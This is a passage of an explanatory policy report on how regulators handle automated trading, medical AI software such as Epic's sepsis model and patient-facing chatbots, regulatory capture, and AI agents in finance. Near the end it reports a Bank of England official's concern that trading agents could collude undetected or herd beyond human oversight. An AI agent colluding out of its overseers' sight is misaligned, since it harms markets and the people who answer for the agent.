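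The FDA also loosened its guidance on wellness products that month. In July 2025 it had warned WHOOP, which makes fitness wristbands, that a feature estimating blood pressure was an unauthorised medical device. Under the new guidance, a wristband can show such estimates without review if its maker does not promote them for diagnosis or treatment and meets some other conditions. These guidance documents are not binding, so the FDA could change which products it reviews without asking Congress, and it could later reverse the change.

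### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early antibiotics can save the patient. Epic Systems, the largest supplier of hospital record software in the United States, offered its customers a model that predicted sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals used it. Epic had built the model using data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. The FDA did not review the model before hospitals started using it.

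Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model independently in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They compared the model's scores with which patients developed sepsis during 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The researchers measured 0.63, not far above the 0.5 that guessing would give. With the alert set at a score of six, the results were as follows:

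| | Developed sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and about seven of every eight patients it flagged did not have sepsis. Doctors had already treated most of the patients it caught, which made it even less useful. Of the 2,552 sepsis cases, the model flagged only 183 in which doctors had not given antibiotics in time.

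This result came from one hospital system, and Epic objected that hospitals need to adjust the model to their own patients. But Kamran and colleagues (2024) found a deeper problem in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, also using Michigan data. The model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time when they used predictions from the whole hospital stay, but only 53% of the time when they used only predictions made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The model seems to have learned partly from signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, and an alert is least useful once they do.

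Epic released a revised version in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own data before using it. In guidance that September, the FDA made clear that such software was a device, but it took no public enforcement action against Epic. In April 2024 the FDA granted a de novo request for a rival product, Sepsis ImmunoScore, after a review that Epic's model had never undergone.

Starting in January 2025, another part of the health department required certified record systems to show hospitals how predictive tools were built and tested. In December 2025 it proposed dropping the requirement. This disclosure would have helped a hospital ask Epic better questions, but it would not have replaced the Michigan study, because Epic's own figures proved too optimistic.

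### Chatbots that give medical advice

The decision-support exclusion covers only software that advises health professionals, so a program that advises patients directly doesn't qualify. General-purpose chatbots stay outside device law because their makers don't present them as tools for diagnosis or treatment.

On 7 January 2026 OpenAI unveiled ChatGPT Health, which lets people connect their medical records to the chatbot. OpenAI says the product supports medical care and is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. *OpenAI's GPT Health nudges AI closer to FDA regulatory divide* (McCarty, 2026) presents the product as a new source of regulatory difficulty for the FDA. The agency can look beyond a company's disclaimer to its advertising and other evidence of what a product is for. But according to MedTech Dive, it has so far treated the big commercial chatbots as outside its remit.

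People use chatbots for medical advice. In October 2025 OpenAI disclosed that more than a million people a week had conversations with ChatGPT that showed signs of possible suicidal planning. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* contrasts this heavy use with the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices, where it finds none authorised for mental health.

A chatbot that does well on tests of medical knowledge may not help the people who use it. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. On their own, the chatbots named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 35%, no better than a control group using their usual sources. Some chatbot users left out important symptoms, and others did not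 pick the right answer from the chatbot's suggestions. The study used chatbots from 2024. Newer ones may ask better questions, but only a test with real users could show that.

In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA took a similar view of disclaimers, reasoning that adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction does not make the instruction less directive (Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026)). This is right, but it applies only to products the FDA already considers devices.

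### Has the FDA authorised a generative AI device?

The Congressional Research Service wrote on 10 June 2026 that the FDA did not appear to have authorised any medical software that uses patient-facing large language models. Fifteen days later, the company UpDoc announced clearance of what it described as the first such software, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026).

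The FDA cleared a product called UpDoc (K253281) on 23 December 2025 and classified it as a drug-dose calculator, according to the agency's database entry, *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2025). According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, a doctor sets the insulin plan for an adult with type 2 diabetes, including the starting dose, the maximum dose and the rule for adjusting it. The patient reports blood sugar readings by voice or text, and the program works out the next dose from the plan. The FDA compared UpDoc with an older insulin program, its predicate, and relied on software documents and usability tests, with no clinical study. The summary names a "Conversation Service" but does not mention AI or a language model.

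The evidence for a language model comes from 2024 press reports, cited in Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), that UpDoc used GPT-4 and Google models. In June, Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies win clearance, was not sure whether the announcement referred to K253281 or to a newer clearance, but by August it treated K253281 as the one announced. After the FDA's August paper, a spokesperson for the health department told MedTech Dive that none of the more than 1,500 AI devices authorised so far was a generative AI device.

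Both accounts can be correct, because the FDA has cleared a product that probably contains a language model but reviewed it as a dose calculator and does not count it as a generative AI device. The FDA's list would not settle this, because UpDoc's public summary has none of the AI terms that staff search for. The FDA has said it will explore ways to tag devices that use language models.

The distinction also matters for safety. Suppose the doctor's plan adds two units of insulin when the average morning reading is above 130. A patient reports readings of 115, but the software records them as 150. The calculator then follows the plan and raises a dose that should have stayed the same, which could push the patient's blood sugar dangerously low. UpDoc's predetermined change control plan requires later changes to leave the dosing calculation unchanged. It lists changes such as new insulin products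 and extra languages, but not a new language model.

Other generative products are reaching patients without authorisation. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA's TEMPO pilot lets companies collect data from real use while exempt from review before sale, and one participant, Limbic, provides therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a generative feature in 2024 that gives wellness recommendations, and said the feature needed no FDA submission.

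### The case for leaving software out

Narrow definitions have advantages. Hospital record systems warn staff about allergies, duplicate drugs and overdue tests. If each warning needed clearance, vendors would offer fewer and update them less often, and FDA reviewers would have less time for riskier products. Doctors also remain responsible for their patients, so they have a strong reason to question bad advice.

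This argument works well for the antibiotic adviser, because a doctor can read the guideline and disagree, but badly for a score that nobody at the bedside can check. Michigan had researchers who could test Epic's model on tens of thousands of hospital stays, but a small rural hospital has no such researchers. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want the FDA to make developers responsible, because developers are best placed to evaluate their own tools. Doctors have an obvious interest in shifting the blame, but they are right that developers have the information needed to evaluate the tools.

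The exclusions let administrative tools reach hospitals quickly. They also draw developers away from harder clinical problems, where a good product would need evidence but might help patients more. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, says that most generative tools are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" and that many companies are choosing administrative uses until the agency clarifies what it requires.

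Access is a better argument, because a person who can't get an appointment may be choosing between a chatbot and no advice, and a patient whose renewal is late may go weeks without blood pressure tablets. Two pilots in Utah are testing whether AI can fill such gaps.

### Utah's prescription pilots

In January 2026, Utah let a company called Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common drugs for chronic conditions, without a doctor approving each renewal. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. A renewal is fairly low-risk because a human has already chosen the drug and the patient has already taken it.

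On 5 October 2026 the state went further and began a pilot in which AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, by Becker's Hospital Review (2026), describes how oversight loosens in stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterward for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

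Staged review should catch common errors but can easily miss rare ones. If the AI makes a serious mistake with 1% of patients, the chance that reviewers will see no such mistake in the first 100 patients is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. That chance falls below 1% over 500 patients. But if the mistake affects only one patient in 1,000, there is still a 61% chance that reviewers will see none in the first 500. That risk may be acceptable for acne creams, but it would not be for a drug that can stop a heart. A state that extended the pilot to such drugs would need to review many more patients at each stage.

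The reviewing doctor also sees mainly what the AI recorded. If a patient never mentions a pregnancy and the AI never asks, the prescription may look reasonable. Checking some patients again from scratch would find errors that a review of the records would miss.

Utah can waive its own rules on who may prescribe but not federal device law, so the FDA could still decide that either program is a medical device and require its maker to seek authorisation.

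## Industry influence, capture and thin resources

Many of the gaps in these rules benefit the companies that the rules don't cover. Some high-frequency firms avoided FINRA membership for decades, and Epic sold its sepsis model to hundreds of hospitals without an FDA review. Regulatory capture, which critics often blame, is one possible cause. Gaps can also arise because a regulator lacks staff or expertise, a new government dislikes a rule, or a court strikes one down.

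### What would prove capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as a process that repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry, through the industry's own intent and action. They think people diagnose it far too easily, and they ask anyone who alleges it to do three things:

1. Say what the public interest is, in terms that evidence or argument could prove wrong.
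2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest.
3. Show that the industry meant to cause the move, and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

A motive alone does little to prove capture. Carpenter and Moss compare it to a murder inquiry in which neighbours heard the victim arguing with his son a few days earlier, which would justify questioning the son but not convicting him. They apply the same standard to a famous letter of 1892, in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new railway regulator, because it would come to adopt the railways' point of view. The letter shows only what Olney expected the regulator to do.

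The public interest is the hardest part to define. In ProMarket, an online publication of the University of Chicago, Carpenter suggests measuring it by the laws that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. By that measure, a court that correctly stops an agency from exceeding its powers has not moved policy away from the public interest, even if an industry group brought the case. The measure fails if lobbyists shaped the law itself, which is one way capture can happen.

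Carpenter and Moss call capture weak if the rules still do more good than harm, and strong if the public would be better off scrapping or completely replacing them. The type most relevant to trading and medical software is corrosive capture, their term for firms getting rules or enforcement loosened. It can happen through culture as well as pressure, when officials come to share the industry's assumptions without noticing.

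The four explanations for a weak rule should leave different traces:

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | The industry pressed for the change and the regulator gave no good public reason for it | Groups with opposing interests wanted the same change |
| Lack of staff or expertise | Work slips on many subjects, including work the industry wants done | The regulator had a detailed draft and dropped it |
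| Change of government | Unrelated rules fall together after an election | The rule stays dead when the other party returns |
| Defeat in court | A judge finds that the agency broke the law or exceeded its powers | The agency gives up before any ruling |

They can also combine. An industry can lobby for a smaller agency budget, for example, or support a candidate who promises to cut rules.

### Regulation Automated Trading

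The CFTC began work on risk controls for automated futures trading in 2013, the year after Knight Capital's losses. In December 2015 its commissioners unanimously proposed Regulation Automated Trading, known as Reg AT. The rule would have required orders to pass pre-trade controls at the trading firm, its broker and the exchange. Some firms that traded only with their own money would have had to register with the CFTC for the first time.

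The most disputed part would have required firms to keep their source code and give it to the CFTC on request. The CFTC would not have needed a subpoena, which firms can challenge in court. Trading firms regard their code as one of their most valuable secrets, and Commissioner Brian Quintenz later called the plan a "likely unconstitutional" overreach.

Source code can be useful evidence, as the spoofing case against Michael Coscia showed. But investigators who already suspect a firm can subpoena its code. Access without a subpoena would have helped mainly with routine inspections, and the CFTC would have needed people who could understand hundreds of firms' programs. The industry therefore had a reasonable objection to this part of the rule.

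The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) records the opposition to the proposed rules. The proposal drew 54 comment letters, and a public meeting in June 2016 brought another 19, all of which raised concerns. In November 2016 the CFTC issued a softer version with controls at two levels instead of three, and received 27 more letters. Critics called the rules too prescriptive and said the costs outweighed the benefits. But two public-interest groups, Americans for Financial Reform and Better Markets, had complained that the original was not prescriptive enough.

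On 25 June 2020 the commissioners voted 3–2 to withdraw Reg AT, with the Republicans in favour and the Democrats against. They proposed three principles for exchanges in its place and adopted them that December. An exchange must have rules to prevent, detect and reduce disruptions from electronic trading, must apply pre-trade controls to all electronic orders, and must tell the CFTC about significant disruptions.

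Heath Tarbert, the CFTC's chairman, argued that Reg AT would have fixed in regulation a list of controls drawn up in 2015, although futures trading had since grown by more than 50%. Rostin Behnam, who voted against both decisions, objected that six pages of rules had become three sentences that required nothing new of exchanges. Quintenz supported the principles but largely agreed with Behnam about their effect, saying the proposal "merely codifies the existing market practice".

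There is good evidence that the industry acted to change the policy. FIA, the futures industry's trade body, reported in *CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal* (2020) that the principles drew on extensive discussions with its members and other market participants. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *Farewell Reg AT, Hello Electronic Trading Principles* lists provisions that the industry had opposed and the principles left out, including those on registration, source code, and the testing and monitoring of trading systems. Quintenz also relied on FIA surveys for evidence that firms and exchanges already had good controls. The surveys may have been accurate, but FIA was not a neutral source.

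Harm to the public is harder to show. Behnam's best example came from autumn 2019, when the data volume from trading in one interest-rate future reportedly rose tenfold. He argued that compulsory message limits could have prevented this. The exchange dealt with it by raising its penalties and cutting off repeat offenders, which gives some support to both sides.

Europe's RTS 6 is a better comparison because it already required firms trading futures by algorithm to test their systems, limit the number of messages they sent and monitor trading in real time. These duties were therefore workable, and the objection to handing over source code was no reason to drop them.

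The party-line vote suggests the change of government mattered, but Behnam himself did not revive Reg AT when he led the CFTC from January 2021 to January 2025. The best explanation is sustained industry opposition, which succeeded once a majority of commissioners agreed with it. This comes close to weak, corrosive capture, although commissioners who sincerely preferred broad principles would have voted the same way.

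### Software that steers investors

In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule to stop brokers and investment advisers from using predictive analytics or AI to steer investors in ways that benefited the firm at the investor's expense (Vedder Price, *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules*, 2025).

Suppose a trading app earns 50 cents on every trade, and its software learns that alerts about fast-rising shares make customers trade more. The average customer loses $2 on each of these trades. Software designed only to raise the app's income will send more alerts. Under the proposal, the firm would have had to look for this conflict of interest and then remove it or neutralise its effect.

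The legal site freewritings.law (2025) describes the proposal as extremely controversial. One reason was its definition of the technology, which critics said was broad enough to include an ordinary spreadsheet. In 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration*, the Insured Retirement Institute, a trade group, said it had strongly advocated withdrawing or significantly revising several SEC proposals and listed this one among its concerns.

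The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025. The SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025) gives no reason, but says any future action would start with a new proposal. According to the law firm Proskauer's *SEC Withdraws Fourteen Rule Proposals*, the agency dropped 14 of the previous administration's proposals at once, including the plan to extend Regulation SCI to the largest brokers.

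A change of government explains the withdrawal much better than capture does. The SEC dropped 13 other rules at the same time, which lobbying against this one would not explain. Industry pressure may still have mattered earlier, because the SEC under Gary Gensler had almost 18 months to finish the rule and did not. The withdrawal left existing law in place, so brokers must still act in a customer's best interest when they recommend an investment, though that duty may not cover an alert that stops short of a recommendation.

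Both agencies were still working on their proposals when the presidency changed party. The CFTC had first asked for comments more than three years earlier. Opponents who can delay a rule until after an election don't need to capture the regulator.

### Who pays for device reviews

The FDA charges device makers to review their products. In fiscal year 2025, the standard fee was $24,335 for a 510(k) submission, $162,235 for a de novo request and $540,783 for premarket approval, according to *Laboratory-developed tests and in vitro diagnostics*. Makers also paid $9,280 a year to register each site. The 2012 editorial *Medical Device Regulation* put the fees at about one-sixth of the FDA's device budget and warned that they made the agency financially dependent on the industry it regulates.

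The FDA renegotiates these fees with the industry every five years. *Characterizing public participation in Prescription Drug User Fee Act reauthorization, 2010–2021* describes a similar process for drugs, in which FDA officials and drug companies meet behind closed doors and agree on a letter of commitments that goes to Congress. Patients and other members of the public meet with the agency separately. The FDA relies more on fees for its work on human drugs, where they provided over 70% of the budget in 2025.

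In return for the money, the FDA agrees to targets for the speed of its reviews. Under the current device agreement, which runs until September 2027, it aims to decide 95% of 510(k) submissions within 90 days, not counting time on hold. Industry negotiators therefore help set the targets Congress uses to judge the agency, and those targets do not cover how many tumours a program misses.

The fee doesn't directly reward the FDA for clearing a product, since a company pays whether or not it wins clearance. The time limit could still tempt a reviewer with doubts on day 85 to let a product through. But the reviewer can also pause the time limit by asking for more data. FDA staff routinely made such requests for one type of detection software, which is fairly good evidence that the targets haven't turned review into a formality.

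The fees probably distort the FDA's work in a different way, by paying mostly for application reviews while no comparable income supports monitoring devices after sale. The agency meets its review targets, but GAO found that it missed its deadline for closing recalls in about three-quarters of cases. Device makers had a legitimate interest in faster reviews. Proving capture would require evidence that they also used the fee negotiations to keep monitoring weak, and their trade groups' open opposition to new monitoring duties doesn't show that.

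The industry has changed how the FDA's device centre behaves. MD+DI's *Industry's Unofficial Training Ground* quotes testimony from Jeffrey Shuren, then the centre's director, about complaints in the early 2010s that FDA rules were driving companies abroad. Policy changes and more money from Congress followed, and in 2014 the centre made excellent customer service a priority. Shuren then reported that the industry's view of the agency had improved markedly. A regulator that treats companies as customers may come to share their view of risk. But a slow, understaffed centre also fails patients who are waiting for good devices, so the reforms did not serve only the industry.

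### Do regulators go easy on future employers?

Many officials later work for the companies they regulated, or for law firms that defend those companies. This "revolving door" could weaken enforcement if officials do favours for future employers, or strengthen it if they work harder to demonstrate their skills.

deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, tested both ideas. They traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31% later joined private law firms. The researchers judged how tough each lawyer had been by the damages the SEC collected, whether prosecutors also brought a criminal case, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive.

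In cases with damages, SEC lawyers who later joined private firms had won more than their colleagues, and they were no less likely to charge the chief executive or to have their cases lead to a criminal prosecution. The toughest were those who went to firms that often defended clients against the SEC, where a favour should have been worth most. Lawyers bound for a firm at the 75th percentile by number of such cases won 28% more in damages on average than those bound for a firm at the median. Their cases were also 6.8% more likely to lead to a criminal prosecution, and they were 7.4% more likely to charge the chief executive.

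However, enforcement was weaker on some measures when lawyers bound for these specialist firms worked in Washington, near the SEC's senior officials, or joined firms with many former SEC staff. Contacts would be especially valuable in those jobs, so favours are a plausible explanation. But the researchers made many such comparisons, and most of the others showed no leniency.

The study's main weakness is that it includes only cases the SEC brought, so it would miss any investigation a lawyer dropped to please a future employer. deHaan and colleagues looked for indirect signs of this in cases with heavy media coverage, which are harder to drop, and found none. An investigator at the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, replied in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC* that current and former SEC staff were in contact long before cases reached litigation.

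The study also did not cover rule-making, where disputes like the one over Reg AT take place. *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) calls the research on SEC staff inconclusive. That is fair for the agency as a whole, but deHaan and colleagues provide evidence against the simplest version of capture theory.

Evidence on the FDA is thinner. Medical Xpress (2023) reports on a study of 766 political appointees who served at the FDA's parent department between 2004 and 2020, which found that 15% came directly from industry and 32% left for it. In some parts of the department, more than half went straight to industry, according to Axios' *1 in 3 HHS appointees leave for industry jobs, study finds* (2023). *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* reports that 15 of 55 FDA staff who reviewed drugs for cancer and blood diseases later worked or consulted for drug companies.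 These figures show that officials have a motive to please industry, but not whether they acted on it, and none of them covers device reviewers.

The best evidence on devices comes from the outside experts who advise the FDA on premarket approval. *Voting behavior during FDA Medical Device Advisory Committee panel meetings* (Maisel-Campbell, Schlessinger and colleagues, 2022) analysed 49 meetings from 2011 to 2016, and a majority backed approval in 43 of them. More experienced advisers were more likely to vote against approval, which is the opposite of what we would expect if advisers gradually came to share the industry's outlook. Each extra meeting an adviser had attended raised the odds of a vote against approval by about 10%. At that rate, someone with a one-in-five chance of voting no would have a chance of about 29% after five more meetings.

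That is a point against cultural capture, although the FDA may just invite its more critical advisers back. The study did not test the effect of industry payments, but an earlier study it cites found a weak link between advisers' financial ties and votes for approval. Few AI-enabled devices go through premarket approval, so even good advisory panels offer little protection against a weak 510(k) decision.

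### Fewer staff and a single commissioner

Staff shortages are much easier to document. The CFTC had 543 full-time staff in April 2026, down 23% from 708 at the end of the 2024 fiscal year, according to FIA's *CFTC chief defends oversight as Congress presses on insider trading risks* (2026). Its chairman, Michael Selig, told Congress that automation and AI had made the agency more efficient. But he also called extra funding "absolutely critical" and planned to expand to 650 staff, which suggests that software had not made up for the people who left. The agency was also taking on more work in digital assets and prediction markets, where people trade on the outcome of events.

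The CFTC normally has five commissioners from both parties, but Selig has served alone since December 2025. *CFTC nominations advance to full Senate following committee approval* (Marquez, 2026) reports that a Senate committee approved one Republican and one Democrat on 30 November. Their nominations will lapse if the full Senate does not confirm them before the new Congress meets on 3 January.

With only one commissioner, the agency can act quickly, but nobody can cast a dissenting vote. The clearest official criticism of the Reg AT withdrawal came from the two commissioners who opposed it, and their statements are in the same public record as the decision. If Selig dropped a similar rule today, outsiders would have to find the decision's weaknesses themselves.

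More staff would not necessarily lead the CFTC to write new rules on automated trading. *Testimony Of CFTC Chairman Michael S. Selig* (2026) lists rolling back "outdated rules and regulations" among the chairman's commitments. The lack of a broader rule is therefore partly a policy choice, while the staff losses mainly threaten the CFTC's ability to enforce its existing rules.

The FDA has lost a similar share of its staff. MedTech Dive, citing federal personnel data, reports a fall of about 21%, or more than 4,400 people, between September 2024 and January 2026. The government laid off about 3,500 of the agency's staff in 2025. It later reinstated some, but many others resigned or retired, according to Morgan Lewis' *Navigating Uncertainty in US FDA's Center for Devices and Radiological Health* (2025). The number who left the device centre has not been made public, because the centre's 2025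 annual report omitted the staff count it usually includes.

The device centre has kept up its visible output. MedTech Dive reports that it authorised 124 new devices in 2025, about as many as in 2024, and was still on course to meet its review targets. It also issued 59 warning letters and 110 recall notices, more than the year before.

The quality of the FDA's work has suffered. Lawyers for device makers told MedTech Dive that the agency's letters now explain problems in less detail, and that new reviewers sometimes reverse their predecessors' positions partway through an application. The agency gave one company its view on how to analyse its AI's performance, then changed its expectations a year later. An anonymous reviewer said that several divisions had no team leads left because they had all gone to work in industry.

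These complaints are evidence that capture did not cause the cuts. Device makers pay fees partly so that the FDA can employ enough reviewers, and they lose money when its advice is unreliable. The reviewers who left for industry may also have done so more for job security than to repay favours.

Rebuilding will be slow. A spokesperson said the FDA was hiring more than 1,000 reviewers, inspectors and investigators, but on 25 March 2026 MedTech Dive found only 13 FDA jobs on the federal recruitment site. A former senior official at the device centre estimated that a new reviewer needs two to three years of training, so someone hired in late 2026 might not be fully trained until 2029.

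A shortage of staff can also increase industry influence, even without lobbying. An agency with few specialists has to ask companies how their systems work and which controls are practical, as the CFTC did when it replaced Reg AT.

### Do heavy rules protect large firms?

George Stigler argued in 1971 that established companies often want regulation because it keeps out competitors. Suppose a new rule costs every trading firm $500,000 a year. That is 10% of revenue for a firm with $5 million in revenue, but 0.1% for one with $500 million. The large firm might support the rule if it drove the small one out of business.

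Device law imposes costs of this kind. The FDA has estimated that the developer of a laboratory test spends about $250,000 on a 510(k) and $4.4 million on premarket approval, and surveys suggest the true costs are much higher. Companies with annual sales of up to $100 million pay lower fees, but they still need the supporting evidence.

Stigler's theory fits these two industries poorly, though. The futures industry's own trade body welcomed the end of Reg AT's approach, and Citadel Securities, one of the largest trading firms, went to court over the cost of the Consolidated Audit Trail. Firms that expected these rules to remove their rivals would have had a reason to support them. The 510(k) route can even help newcomers by letting them use a competitor's product as their predicate, as Aidoc did with Viz.AI's stroke software. Moss and Carpenter write in their book's conclusion that the old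 picture of incumbents buying barriers to entry is increasingly hard to reconcile with modern regulation.

Looser rules can protect established companies too. The radiology petition that the FDA refused would have exempted only makers that already had a clearance, so a start-up would still have faced a full review before competing with them.

### Which explanation fits each case

Industry influenced several of the main cases, but capture is not the best single explanation for any of them. The dealer rule has two explanations, since a court struck it down and the SEC's new leaders then dropped the appeal. The hardest case to judge is the decision to keep 510(k) after the Institute of Medicine recommended replacing it, because a practical regulator could have wanted the same result as a self-interested industry.

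| Case | Best explanation | What would strengthen the case for capture |
|---|---|---|
| Reg AT withdrawn, 2020 | Industry opposition, then a change of government | Evidence that the dropped controls would have prevented serious errors |
| Predictive-analytics rule withdrawn, 2025 | Change of government | Records showing that the SEC dropped it at firms' request |
| Dealer rule struck down, 2024 | Defeat in court, then a change of government | Evidence that funds had influenced the decision to drop the appeal |
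| Audit trail's long delay | Disputes over design and cost, then defeat in court | Evidence that exchanges or brokers stalled to avoid surveillance |
| 510(k) kept after 2011 | Practical need and industry support, in unknown proportions | Evidence that lobbying changed votes in Congress |
| Weak monitoring of medical AI | Limited staff and legal powers, with fees favouring review | Evidence that makers used the fee talks to block monitoring |

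## How the same regulators are responding to AI agents

As of December 2026, financial and medical regulators had mostly responded to AI agents by giving advice, asking questions or recommending further work, rather than by imposing new requirements. Their older binding rules do cover some of what agents do, such as placing share orders.

| Date in 2026 | Body | Action | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 April | CFTC | Named the staff of a task force whose subjects include autonomous systems | Staff group |
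| 17 April | US bank regulators | Revised their guidance on models and left agents out | Guidance |
| 30 June | Bank of England | Questioned whether existing rules suit agents | Speech |
| 6 July | FCA | Published the Mills Review of AI in retail finance | Recommendations |
| 18 August | FDA | Published a discussion paper on generative AI | Consultation |
| 26 November | Bank of England | Assessed the risks agents pose to financial stability | Report |

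### Few agents trade or pay yet

The Bank of England and the FCA published their latest survey of AI in UK finance in October. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms took part and 105 answered detailed questions about agents. Of those 105 firms, 80% had deployed agents, most commonly for coding and office work. Forty-six percent had agents that could act within preset rules, and 22% had agents that needed human approval for certain actions. Only 2%, or about two firms, had agents that could start and finish actions with little human involvement. No more than 9% expected agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes within a year.

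A Chinese news report on the survey, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), adds that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself. This presumably refers to newer kinds of AI, since large trading firms have let conventional programs place orders for decades.

Regulators therefore have a chance to introduce controls before AI agents are widely used. They missed that chance with high-frequency trading, which was already a large part of the market by the flash crash of May 2010. Most of the controls came afterwards.

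The survey also found weaknesses in how firms oversee the AI they already have. Nearly all firms had a firm-wide AI policy, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms rated most important. Only 24% of firms said they understood such systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances, much as the FCA had found in 2025 with outside trading algorithms. All these figures are self-reported, so the real gaps may be wider.

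### US bank regulators leave agents out

Banks use statistical models for many tasks, such as estimating whether a borrower will repay a loan. In 2011 US regulators issued guidance on managing the risk that a model is wrong or that staff misuse it. Banks responded by spending heavily on documentation and regular independent checks.

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced that guidance. The new version, announced in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI, which the OCC calls "novel and rapidly evolving".

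Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with a statistical model, and an agent reads the score, asks for missing documents and recommends a decision. The guidance covers the scoring model but not the agent, even though the agent is harder to test and closer to the final decision.

The regulators had a reasonable motive, because detailed tests for agents could be out of date within months. The CFTC's chairman made a similar objection to Regulation Automated Trading in 2020. Banks must still operate safely and obey lending laws, whatever software they use.

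Including agents in the guidance might not have changed much. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) explains that the new version is shorter and less specific, and that supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. Excluding agents is still harmful because it leaves bank examiners without a shared standard for judging them. A commentary in American Banker criticises leaving banks to solve the problems of agentic AI themselves.

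According to Davis Polk (2026), the three agencies promised to issue a public request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including agents. The request would only gather comments, so the agencies would still have to write the guidance afterward.

In London, by contrast, members of an expert group that advises the Bank of England and the FCA discussed in February 2026 how the PRA's existing guidance on model risk applies to generative AI, including the prompts and retrieved documents that feed it. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), they also thought that keeping a "human in the loop" would become harder as firms adopted agents. The group doesn't make rules, but working from the existing guidance at least gives firms a starting point.

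### The Bank of England's change of emphasis

Jonathan Hall sits on the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole UK financial system. In May 2024 he warned about "deep trading agents", programs that trade partly on their own and that their human traders may not fully understand. Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* reports his concern that the agents could collude undetected or worsen a market shock. He added that heads of trading would be responsible if anything went wrong.

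A parliamentary committee later accused the Bank of England of taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. The Bank disagreed in an April 2026 letter, pointing to its scenario analysis and simulations (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). In the same letter, the Bank said the evidence suggested that financial firms had not yet adopted more advanced forms of AI (Bank of England, 2026).

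Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, was more doubtful about existing rules in *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June. Breeden (2026) said that "our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that it was unrealistic to expect a human to oversee everything they did. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, described this as a potential shift after the Bank had insisted for years that existing frameworks were enough. The shift was smaller than that suggests, because Breeden said only that more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability "may be needed" and did not propose any.

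Her main worry about trading was that many agents might react to the same event in the same way. Suppose 20 funds each hold £500 million of one government bond, and each lets an agent sell up to £100 million without approval. If the agents use different models and only four respond to a worrying headline by selling £50 million each, other investors must buy £200 million of bonds. If all 20 use the same model and each sells £50 million, other investors must buy £1 billion within minutes, even though every agent has stayed within its limit.

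The Financial Policy Committee likewise said in November that agents could disrupt markets even if each one did what its owner intended, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The committee also thought that agents could make deposits move faster, leaving banks less time to respond.

The Bank is studying such herding through Project Logos, with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own. Researchers have agents built on large language models manage investment portfolios in a simulated market, to learn which design choices make them act alike. The simulations can compare designs, but they can't show how often real agents will herd, because real funds have clients, competitors and managers who can intervene.

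Breeden suggested two remedies for researchers to explore. The first was for developers to build public goals into what an agent tries to maximise. For example, an agent might subtract a penalty from its profits whenever it sold heavily into a falling market. A fund that did this alone would probably earn less than its rivals, so the penalty would have to be compulsory. The second was a market-wide circuit breaker or kill switch for use if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

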